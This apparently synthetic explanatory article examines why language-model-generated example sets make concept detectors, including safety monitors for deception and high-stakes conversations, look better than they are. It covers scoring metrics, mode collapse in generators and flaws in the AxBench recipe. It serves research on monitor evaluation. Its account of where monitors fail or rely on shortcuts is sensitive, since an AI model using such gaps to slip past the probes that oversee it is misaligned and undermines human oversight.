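# Limited diversity and coverage in language-model-generated examples for concept detection

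## What a generated test set for concept detection contains and how detectors are scored on it

Concept detection means deciding whether a text, or a language model's internal activity while it processes that text, expresses a named concept such as sarcasm, deception or a high-stakes situation. A detector needs labelled examples for training and separate ones for testing. For most concepts no such collection exists, so researchers have a language model write one. The generated examples tend to resemble one another, omit whole kinds of case, and show the concept in its most obvious form. A detector can therefore score better on them than it would on text from real users.

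Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, count any feature that people can understand as a concept, including behaviours, tasks, entities, pieces of knowledge and personality traits. Much of the current interest in detecting concepts comes from safety. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used these tools as diagnostics, to find where a model's internals hold particular information, and later as monitors that flag deceptive intent or high-stakes conversations.

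### Four ways to produce a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. If a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, a detector can measure how far a given activation lies along that direction.

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. A researcher runs the model on examples with the concept and examples without it, averages the activations *h* in each group, and takes the difference:

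v = mean(h over positive examples) − mean(h over negative examples)

The result is a reading vector, v. To score a new text with activation h, the detector takes the dot product h · v by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose activations held only two numbers. If the positives average (3, 1) and the negatives (1, 1), then v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). A text with activation (2.5, 4) scores 5, and one with activation (0.5, 4) scores 1. The second number has no influence because its average is the same in both groups. The term "reading vector" comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which mostly extracted the direction with principal component analysis and listed the difference of means as an option for labelled data.

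A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations. The linear version also uses a dot product, but an optimiser chooses the direction *w*. It converts h · w into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h·w)),

and adjusts *w* until p comes out high on the positives and low on the negatives. The two methods can disagree about the direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a case in which truth lies along one direction, an unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it, and logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, fails to recover the direction for truth. The difference of means recovers it, and classifies about as accurately. Neither method has anything but its examples to go on, though. If every sarcastic training example opens with "Oh" and no sincere one does, part of the direction will stand for "Oh".

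Both methods give one score per token, and the detector has to merge these into a single score for the text, such as by taking the mean or the maximum. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes reading only the last token did consistently poorly, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation.

Another way to detect a concept is to ask a model whether it is present. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) asked a yes-or-no question about each sentence and scored the sentence by P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75. McKenzie and colleagues got frequent refusals, so they instead compared the probabilities the model gave to two ready-made continuations, one calling the conversation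 high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes. A prompted model needs no training examples, but it takes far more compute to run than a probe, which reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. McKenzie and colleagues estimated the difference at about a factor of a million.

The last detector uses only the text, not the model. It is a logistic regression fitted to counts of how often each word occurs. Because it has no access to word order, it is a useful check on the data. If it does well, much of the label can be predicted from vocabulary alone. McKenzie and colleagues used such a classifier to remove generated examples dominated by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

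### What the set contains

A generated set is a collection of labelled texts written by one language model, the generator. Positives contain the concept and negatives do not. Most negatives are easy, such as a recipe in a test for sarcasm. A hard negative lacks the concept but resembles a text that has it. For example, one of the low-stakes texts that McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write is a furious plea to stop arguing about where to have dinner while everybody starves. It resembles a high-stakes text because its tone is desperate, but nothing is at stake. Hard negatives also occur naturally in human-written text. Hazenoot and colleagues point out that when sentences are selected by environmental keywords, one containing "green" may be about a traffic light.

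Such a set can serve as training data, test data or both, and readers need to know which to interpret a score. McKenzie and colleagues trained on generated text and tested on existing outside datasets, most of them human-written, so patterns peculiar to the generator could lower their probe's score but were unlikely to raise it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 500 concepts, uses generated examples for both training and testing. A detector can therefore learn a pattern peculiar to the generator during training and score higher on the test because of it.

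Researchers accept that risk because collecting real examples is often unworkable. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) observes that labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts most worth monitoring. Examples of even a familiar concept can be hard to collect. Sarcasm makes up less than 1% of text on social media, according to Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) in *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models*, so an annotator would have to read more than 10,000 random posts to find 100 sarcastic ones. Shortcuts such as collecting posts that their writers marked as sarcastic produce noisy labels.

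Generating the examples for one concept costs less than one US cent, according to the project page for Stanford NLP's *AxBench*. This agrees with the paper's figures of less than $0.00006 per example and 144 training examples per concept, which give a total below $0.0087.

### From scores to a grade

Suppose a sarcasm detector gives six invented posts these scores:

| Post | Sarcastic? | Score |
|---|---|---|
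| "Lovely parking. Were your eyes open?" | yes | 0.9 |
| "Sure, a fourth meeting is just what today needs" | yes | 0.7 |
| "Well, that went about as I expected" | yes | 0.4 |
| "Wow, you remembered my birthday!" | no | 0.6 |
| "The bus was twenty minutes late" | no | 0.3 |
| "The shop closes at six on Sundays" | no | 0.1 |

The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The posts at 0.9 and 0.7 score above all three negatives, so six pairs are correct. The post at 0.4 scores above two negatives but below the birthday message. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore correct, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

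Ties count as half a correct pair, as in the formula that Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives, where S⁺ is the score of a random positive and S⁻ that of a random negative:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Counting a tied pair as half matters for detectors that give only a few distinct scores. The prompted model in AxBench could answer only 0, 1 or 2, so many of its pairs must be ties.

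Hazenoot and colleagues tested detectors on sentences that experts had labelled as concerning corporate governance or not. The yes-or-no answer of the model Qwen-3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.83, and a linear probe on the model's activations reached 0.91. A direction from a more elaborate extraction method than the difference of means reached 0.86, and weighted counts of words and word pairs reached 0.89. The scores for the answer and the direction come from 500 test sentences, while those for the probe and the word counts come from cross-validation over all 2,000. Word counts can therefore do well on human-written text too, so a high score for them does not by itself prove that a set is artificial.

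AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to using one. A monitor in use needs a threshold for raising alarms, and someone has to deal with the false alarms. Detectors are therefore also scored on their detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. To measure it at 1%, evaluators set the threshold so that at most 1% of negatives score above it, then calculate the share of positives that score above it.

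The detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate can be very low even when AUROC is high. Suppose a test set has 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, and 20 of the negatives score higher than every positive while the rest score lower. The AUROC is 0.98, because each positive outscores 980 of the 1,000 negatives. But any threshold low enough to catch a positive also flags those 20 negatives, which is a false-positive rate of 2%, so the detection rate at 1% is zero. Without those 20 hard negatives, the test set would give the same detector a perfect score on both measures.

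Published results are less extreme but show the same pattern. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe, which weights tokens by a learned function, had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. In their tests, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best prompted or finetuned model. On the same benchmark, Gao's detector, which combined activations with features of the visible text, had an AUROC of 0.957. It detected 64% of the positives with a threshold set in advance to target a 5% false-positive rate.

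The rarer a concept is, the larger the share of a detector's flags that are false positives. If 100 of 10,000 posts are sarcastic, a detector with a 43% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 43 posts correctly and 99 incorrectly.

Small test sets cannot support this measure at all. With 50 negatives, a single false alarm is already a rate of 2%. Gao gives a minimum for the number of independent negatives *m* needed to fix a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below α with confidence 1 − δ:

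m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Certifying that a threshold's false-positive rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence, takes at least 59 negatives. A 1% rate takes at least 299, and even then the detector may not find any positives at that threshold. AxBench has about 72 test examples per concept, including positives.

### Repetition, missing kinds and missing borderline cases

None of these measures assess how well the test set represents the real range of cases. A generated set can misrepresent that range in three separate ways, and sarcasm provides an example of each.

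Repetition is the easiest problem to see. A generator asked for 200 sarcastic posts might return 150 complaints about office meetings that begin "Oh, great". Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 when they compared hundreds of real and ChatGPT-written sarcastic texts. The generated texts covered only a few topics and often began with words such as "Oh" and "Wow". AUROC counts the 150 complaints as 150 tests, though they show little more about the detector than a handful would. The score therefore looks more precise than it is, and a detector that responds to "Oh, great" will score well.

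Deleting the near-copies would leave about 50 varied posts, but all of them might still be open insults. The set would then have poor coverage because it would lack whole kinds of sarcasm. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) sorts sarcasm into seven kinds, including obnoxious ("Did you get your license in a cereal box?"), polite (the insincere compliment) and deadpan. A detector might have an AUROC of 0.98 on obnoxious sarcasm and 0.5, which is chance, on deadpan. It would score 0.98 on a test set of insults, but 0.74 on a set with equal numbers of both kinds and the same negatives. The kinds to cover depend on the concept and on who draws up the list. For the concept "the reply follows the instruction", Checkervarty distinguished six ways of failing, including refusing without justification and embellishing a text that the model should have left alone.

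A set might contain all seven kinds of sarcasm and still show each at full strength. Missing from it would be the borderline cases, such as a colleague's "Great, thanks" after somebody moves a deadline, which careful readers could label either way. Some kinds have more of these than others. In *Sarc7*, human agreement was 87% for self-deprecating sarcasm, 55% for deadpan and 39% for brooding, which hides frustration behind politeness. (The annotators were choosing among kinds, so part of the disagreement is over which sort of sarcasm a line contains.)

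Borderline cases directly affect a detector's grade. In the table of six posts, removing the doubtful one, "Well, that went about as I expected", raises the same detector's AUROC from 0.89 to 1.0. Removing the birthday message, the hard negative, has the same effect.

Researchers sometimes make such cuts on purpose, to keep their labels clean. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, then discarded texts rated 4 to 7 and any whose rating the model was unsure of. They filtered both their generated training data and their outside test data this way, so even the scores on human-written text cover only clear cases.

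## Why a language model keeps writing the same few examples

A language model often returns a few likely outputs again and again, even when many others would be valid. Researchers call this mode collapse, and it can lead to repetition, missing kinds of examples and missing borderline cases. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, up to eight times each, and 95% of the answers were "oak". When psychologists asked people to name trees, 31% said oak first.

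Developers train a generator in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on instructions paired with replies, so that it answers requests. Preference training makes the kinds of replies that raters preferred more likely. Many models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Researchers disagree about which of these stages reduces the variety of the model's output most.

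### Raters prefer familiar text

The most fully worked-out explanation concerns preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour text that is familiar and easy to process, even when an unusual reply would serve just as well. They call this typicality bias. To express it in a formula, they use the base model's probability for a reply as a measure of how typical the reply is. The reward for reply y to prompt x is then

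r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how well the reply does the task, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model gives that reply, ε is noise, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, typicality adds nothing to the reward.

Preference training maximises this reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is known: multiply the base model's probability for each reply by exp(r/β) and rescale. The bias term contributes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which equals π_ref to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref already there gives

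π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among replies that do the task equally well, the last factor is the same and cancels. This leaves the base model's distribution raised to a power above one, which shifts probability from less likely replies to more likely ones. Requests for test examples often have many equally good answers. For example, an insult and a deadpan remark are equally good answers to "write a sarcastic post".

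Suppose a base model writes four kinds of sarcastic post in the shares below, and α equals β, so γ is 2. The squared shares are 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.365. Dividing each squared share by that total gives the new shares.

| Kind of sarcasm | Share before | Share after squaring | Expected in 72 posts, before | Expected in 72 posts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open insult | 50% | 68% | 36 | 49 |
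| Insincere compliment | 30% | 25% | 22 | 18 |
| Deadpan remark | 15% | 6% | 11 | 4 |
| Brooding remark | 5% | 0.7% | 4 | 0.5 |

If the generator writes 72 positives independently, reducing the share of brooding remarks from 5% to 0.68% raises the chance that the set contains none from about 0.02 (0.95^72) to about 0.61 (0.9932^72). A set of 720 would almost certainly contain some, but only about five, which is too few to affect an AUROC much.

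Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias using HelpSteer, a collection of replies rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. The fitted α was 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of two standard deviations in a reply's relative typicality raised its chance of being preferred by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other datasets, including one rated by GPT-4, the preferred reply was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

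This is good evidence that α is above zero, but it does not establish the size of γ. The team fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. β also depends on the developer's settings, so the squaring in the example is only an illustration. Under the formula, a power above one can make the most probable of several equally good replies even more probable, but it cannot change which of them is most probable.

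### Disagreement over the training stage

Zhang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that much of the narrowing happens before preference training starts. They had versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 from successive stages of training write poems, and scored how much the poems differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. SFT cut the score by more than half, to 20.8%, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, roughly halved it again, to 10.8%.

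Parikh also found that the largest change came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published checkpoints, the share of answers matching the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after SFT, then barely changed. Part of that increase comes from the model learning to answer questions, so Parikh compared the probabilities that base models gave to about six leading answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

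*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) concludes that a model's favourite examples come from pretraining and that supervised fine-tuning only reveals and amplifies them. The base model Llama 3.1 8B, given a bare introduction to a metaphor about time, wrote completions that ranged from rubber bands to worms. When the introduction was preceded by "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of the metaphors were about a river.

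They then fine-tuned the model on roughly a thousand examples, adding one metaphor for each of five topics. If the metaphor used an image the model already tended to produce, that image went on to appear in 48 to 92% of outputs. If it used food, as in "time is a sandwich", the image never became common. Five to seven copies of a food metaphor did make it common, so supervised fine-tuning can introduce a new common image if the data repeat it.

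Chat templates, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, may have the same effect as the cheerful opening phrase. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers significantly constrain what instruction-tuned models write for open-ended prompts.

Not everyone puts the main loss at SFT. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, cite work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO drove it down. The training data may explain the conflict. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three lines of models that all start from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base, across 15 tasks:

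| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (SFT data from two teacher models) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (SFT data from broader sources) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Both lines that included SFT lost the most diversity at that stage, but the split between SFT and DPO varied with the data. The Think line, which had narrower SFT data, lost nearly everything at SFT, while the Instruct line lost a good deal more at DPO. The two lines ended with nearly the same diversity. The Instruct line's SFT began from the Think model rather than from the base, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes, which were worth removing.

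How much a model repeats itself is hard to predict from a list of its training stages. According to Parikh, of two DeepSeek releases that descend from the same base model, one gave the same answer eight times out of eight in 35 of 96 categories, while the other did so in only 7. Anyone choosing a generator therefore has to test the particular release.

### The lighthouse keeper

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced one repeated output back to training documents. They gave four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five versions of the request "write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% contained a lighthouse, 48% a keeper and 27% a character called Elias. 88.3% contained at least one of 11 such words.

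"Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, so how common the words are in fiction doesn't seem to explain why the models repeat them. The name was also rare in the pretraining data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models whose training data the researchers could search. Of the 78,958 stories they found in the data for later training stages, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share rose over those stages, from 3.0% of stories in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

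So a small number of documents, most of which appeared late in training, may have had a very large effect. The evidence is correlational, because Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain the model without those stories. They speculate that alignment steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content that fill many of the other stories, which would leave the lighthouse as a safe choice.

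Parikh found a similar case with the request "pick a word", where 46% of all answers were "serendipity". The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never produced it in 199 attempts. After SFT it was the top answer, at 14%, and later training stages reduced its share. Typicality bias cannot easily account for this, because raising probabilities to a power does not promote an answer that was nearly absent, so some favourites must come from the tuning data.

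The builder of a test set cannot use word frequency in ordinary text to guess which examples a generator will produce most often. Among the words the models gave, their top answer was the most common in ordinary text in only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories.

### Prompts that name the concept, and calls without memory

The usual way to get a positive example is to name the concept in the prompt, and models tend to respond with the concept's standard example. Small changes in wording can affect how often they do this. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, 30% of answers were diamond, but when he asked a smaller panel of models for "a precious stone", 88% were. The prompt "Name an unusual fruit" tripled the number of different fruits, from 4 to 12, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

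Models reuse stock material in longer texts too. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open models, and every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Asked for a haiku about incarceration, models from two different families began "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". A detector for the concept "imprisonment" could do well on such poems by responding to mentions of walls. The words "minor" and "trivial" created the same risk in McKenzie and colleagues' generated low-stakes texts.

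Borderline cases are probably scarce for the same reason. A colleague might write "Great, thanks", but a model asked for sarcasm is unlikely to, because nothing in the message marks it as a good example.

Repetition builds up further because a generation run usually consists of many separate calls, each with no record of the earlier ones. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5-mini for five exam questions at a time, 200 times over. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The figure was 4% for packaging ideas, so the subject makes a large difference. Every call draws from the same distribution, so the likely items come up again even though the model itself does not become more repetitive during the run.

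Adding a fixed list of banned items to every prompt does not stop the repetition. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the most overused character names across 20 models, the models overused new names instead, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half.

### Why temperature changes the wording more than the subject

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities for each token. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the kind of sarcasm depended on a single token, a temperature of 2 would exactly undo the squaring in the earlier example.

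Temperature affects every token in a text. At most positions, several near-synonyms have similar probabilities, so two posts will rarely match word for word at any ordinary setting. But the subject often depends on a few early tokens where one option is much more likely than the rest. If "office meeting" has a probability of 90% and one alternative has 10%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 lowers the probability of "office meeting" only to 84%. A much higher temperature would lower it further, but would also make wrong words more likely throughout the text.

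A model's wording can become more varied while its content becomes less varied. Karouzos and colleagues found that, between the base model and the final Think model, a measure of varied phrasing in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Yun and colleagues found that outputs stayed similar in meaning even at high temperatures.

Temperature has more effect when the answer consists only of the subject. Several lightly tuned models in Parikh's census gave much more conventional one-word answers at temperature 0 than at 1. But 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards, showed no change when he requested temperature 0. The setting may therefore not be available in many current generators.

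### Whether newer models still narrow

By most measures, recent language models keep giving the same few answers. Parikh's panel includes models as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with answers collected between July and October 2026. In the 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of model answers and 36% of people's first answers. The human figures come from American undergraduates around 2004, and a broader population would probably give even more varied answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports a starker case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 graphs correctly in all eight attempts at each but produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per graph.

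The trend over time is less clear. In Parikh's census, answers became more common with successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models, but less common with several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that different providers' models grew more alike over three years of releases. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows, on three measures covering 2024 to 2026, that different providers' models grew less alike while each model's own outputs grew more similar. Similarity within one model is the relevant measure for a set of examples written by a single generator.

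Some well-known evidence of narrowing is weaker than it first seemed. Jiang and colleagues' 2025 paper "Artificial Hivemind" counted two replies as alike if their similarity score passed 0.8. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that 20 to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also pass, simply because both replies answer the same prompt. The original pairs passed two to three times as often, so some evidence of narrowing remains. Parikh's exact matching of single words avoids this problem but provides no evidence about longer texts.

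Schaeffer and colleagues also examined 750 metaphors for time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, but the models used 36 other comparisons too, including pickpockets and glaciers. Because the models already produce these alternatives, a different prompt can make them more common, as it did in their tests. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity by asking for several replies with their probabilities. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity cannot be addressed during generation alone, but they tested switching off the model's written reasoning, not varying the prompt.

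Further fine-tuning can reverse the narrowing. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared how often two replies to the same prompt match in a model and in a human population. For three of the four small models they tested on survey questions, the ratio of the model's rate to the human rate began between 1.6 and 2.9. For comparison, squaring in the sarcasm example raises the chance that two posts are of the same kind from 36.5% to 53.4%, a ratio of 1.46. Fine-tuning on enough real responses brought the ratio close to 1 for all four models. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people, and fine-tuning moved those towards the human level too.

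They also proved that the gap must close as the model approaches the human distribution. If p is the human distribution and q the model's, their matching probabilities C differ by at most

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

where KL(p‖q) measures how badly q predicts samples from p. Reducing it takes a large sample of real text from the population that the test set should represent, which for most monitored concepts is exactly what researchers lack.

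## Reading a benchmark's generation recipe: AxBench

It is hard to predict which examples a language model will tend to generate, but researchers often publish the prompts they gave it. Readers can use those prompts to identify cases the dataset will lack before anyone measures it. AxBench, released in January 2025, is a good example to study because Wu and colleagues published the prompt for each step and other researchers still use the data. The benchmark compares methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a concept, for instance by adding a vector to its activations.

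### From feature descriptions to labelled texts

AxBench's concepts come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to break a model's activations into thousands of separate features. A language model (usually GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini) had already written a short description of each feature, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos". Wu and colleagues took these descriptions from the website Neuronpedia. They sampled 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, both open models from Google. The headline results are averages over these four sets.

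They then built the examples for each concept from these ingredients:

| Ingredient | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Genre | GPT-4o mini labels the concept as text, code or maths |
| Seed instructions | Public datasets: Dolly-15K for text, a collection of Python exercises for code, GSM8K for maths |
| Positives | GPT-4o mini answers an instruction from the concept's genre and works the concept in |
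| Ordinary negatives | The Gemma model under study answers instructions from all genres, with no mention of any concept |
| Hard negatives (test set only) | GPT-4o mini uses a word related to the concept in a different sense |

Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. The exact number of test examples varies with how many valid hard negatives GPT-4o mini could produce. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) gives the test split as 36 positives and 36 negatives.

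To save money, all the concepts in a set share their ordinary negatives. AxBench lists 36,216 training examples per set, which is 500 × 72 positives plus only 216 negatives. Any oddity in those 216 texts therefore affects the results for all 500 concepts. The paper describes no check that a shared negative lacks the concept. One of the sampled concepts is "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", and most answers to most questions contain such statements. Negatives mislabelled in this way would lower a good detector's score, so this flaw would make the test harder, while others make it easier.

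The genre mix described in the paper doesn't quite match the released data. According to the paper, 70% of the instructions for negatives come from text, 15% from code and 15% from maths, but *MetaSteer* (2026), which uses the same data, counts 72 negatives from each genre. The difference matters because a detector could score well on a code concept by recognising code and nothing about the concept. With the paper's mix, every positive would outscore the 85% of ordinary negatives that aren't code and tie with the other 15%, for an AUROC of 0.85 + 0.15/2 = 0.925. This shortcut disappears if each concept is instead paired only with the 72 negatives from its own genre, which would also explain the total of 144. Anyone reusing the data would need to check which negatives go with which concept.

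### Positives with the concept forced in

The prompt for positive examples gives GPT-4o mini an instruction and a concept. The response must include elements related to the concept, "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", and should avoid copying words from the concept's description if possible.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes two of the resulting texts. In one, the instruction is to list some minor houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire* and the concept is online gambling. All four sentences of the answer contain gambling language: a deck of cards, a slot machine, chips on a roulette table, a playing card. The other text explains what a fixed asset is in finance by comparing it to proteins, enzymes and nucleic acids, because the concept is biochemical compounds.

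These texts are far from the usual examples of gambling or biochemistry, so the seed instructions do add variety. What stays the same is the way the concept appears. It decorates an answer about something else, usually as a string of comparisons, and it is hard to miss. A set built this way will contain few or no texts in which:

- the concept is the actual subject, such as a casino's terms of service or a message from someone who has lost money at poker
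- the concept appears once, in passing, in a long document
- the reader has to infer the concept, as when somebody asks how to hide withdrawals from a joint account
- careful readers would disagree about whether the concept is present

The first of these may matter most in practice, because a gambling monitor would mainly process text in which people talk about gambling. A detector's AxBench score provides no evidence of how well it handles such text.

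The format is also narrow. Every example is a single instruction with a single answer. In the test sets, instructions average about 18 tokens and answers about 89. AxBench contains no long conversations or documents, where a detector has the most chances to produce a false positive.

The strange positives make sense for training steering methods, which use the same texts. A steered model is supposed to mention the Golden Gate Bridge whether or not the user asked about bridges, so a positive should show the concept in an answer to an unrelated question, and a negative should show how the model answers without steering. Reusing the texts to test detection is a problem because the concepts a detector looks for normally appear where they are relevant.

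### Hard negatives from ambiguous words

AxBench includes only one kind of near miss, in which a word related to the concept appears in an unrelated sense. GPT-4o mini lists up to ten common English words closely related to the concept, then looks for another common meaning of each word that is unrelated to the concept. A further prompt compares the two meanings, and the recipe keeps the new one only if it is "entirely unrelated" to the concept, with no overlap in meaning, context or usage. GPT-4o mini then writes an answer that uses the word in its other sense and avoids any mention of the concept.

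For gambling, the list might include "deck", whose other meaning might be the deck of a ship. A text about scrubbing the deck is a useful test because it catches a detector that responds to the word regardless of context. A text about day trading, insurance or a family card game without stakes would confuse a gambling detector more. None of these could become a hard negative in AxBench, because each overlaps with gambling and the comparison prompt rejects any overlap.

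The rule sensibly ensures that the negatives really are negative, but it does so by excluding borderline cases. The effect is worse for concepts that matter to safety. For deception, the ambiguous word "lie" would yield texts about lying in bed, while texts about an honest mistake, a surprise party or a novel with an unreliable narrator would be excluded as too closely related.

Some concepts have no hard negatives. The word-listing prompt instructs GPT-4o mini to return nothing if the concept is too broad or refers to a specific technical term, computer program or fact. For those concepts, the test compares Gemma's answers to unrelated questions with texts into which GPT-4o mini forced the concept.

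### Detection results

Wu and colleagues report these mean AUROCs, averaged over the four sets:

| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Prompted model (GPT-4o mini) | 0.929 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature the description came from | 0.695 |

The bag of words, a word-count classifier, splits each text at the spaces and learns from the same 144 training texts. It puts 91.4% of positive-negative pairs in the right order, compared with 94.2% for the difference in means, which uses the activations and makes about a third fewer errors. The gap varies between the sets, from 5.1 percentage points at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model to 0.9 points at layer 31. At layer 20 of the smaller model, the bag of words (93.1%) beat the prompted model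 (92.1%).

The prompted detector, GPT-4o mini, rated how clearly each text contained the concept, with no training examples from which to learn the generator's habits. Its score of 0.929 therefore suggests that most labels are right and that most positives show the concept plainly. The score is weaker evidence that a human reader would agree, because GPT-4o mini had also generated most of the texts.

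The better of the two sparse autoencoder versions scores 0.222 higher, and differs only in using the labelled training examples to pick a feature. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the original version's weakness to poor feature descriptions. The training examples may also help a detector fit both the concept and the generator's style, which would apply to every trained detector in the table.

### Why counting words works so well

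Wu and colleagues say in one sentence that the bag of words exploits "statistical biases inherent in LLM-generated data". This is probably right, but at least three things could produce the same score, and only two of them are faults in the data.

A word counter trained on 72 positives can recognise a new one only if it shares words with them. If GPT-4o mini uses the same few words, such as "roulette", "chips" and "slot machines", whenever it has to mention gambling, the training texts will contain most of the gambling words in the test texts. Human writers would refer to gambling in more ways, including slang, brand names and euphemisms, so 72 examples would cover a smaller share of them.

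GPT-4o mini wrote the positives, and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. The prompt for positives asks for plain text, while the sample responses that the paper prints from its instruction pool contain bold headings and bullet points. If the negatives look like those samples, the asterisks alone would identify many of them. Even a classifier that splits text at spaces would pick up a lone asterisk, since it counts it as a word.

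The hard negatives limit how far this shortcut can go, because GPT-4o mini wrote those too. Suppose a detector recognised only the author. Its positives would outscore every ordinary negative and tie with every hard one. If hard negatives make up a share *f* of the negatives, then

AUROC = (1 − f) + f/2 = 1 − f/2

If half the negatives were hard, the detector would score 0.75. It could match the bag-of-words score of 0.914 only if fewer than about 17% were hard. The paper's dataset statistics don't separate hard negatives from ordinary ones, so the formula gives a limit for any assumed share of hard negatives but can't be used to estimate the actual effect.

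The training method may strengthen the shortcut. The training data contains no hard negatives, so nothing in it discourages a detector from using the generator's style. The linear probe also learns from individual tokens, and every token in a positive text counts as positive, including the many unrelated to the concept. In the answer about *A Song of Ice and Fire*, "roulette" is one token among about a hundred, while the generator's style is present throughout.

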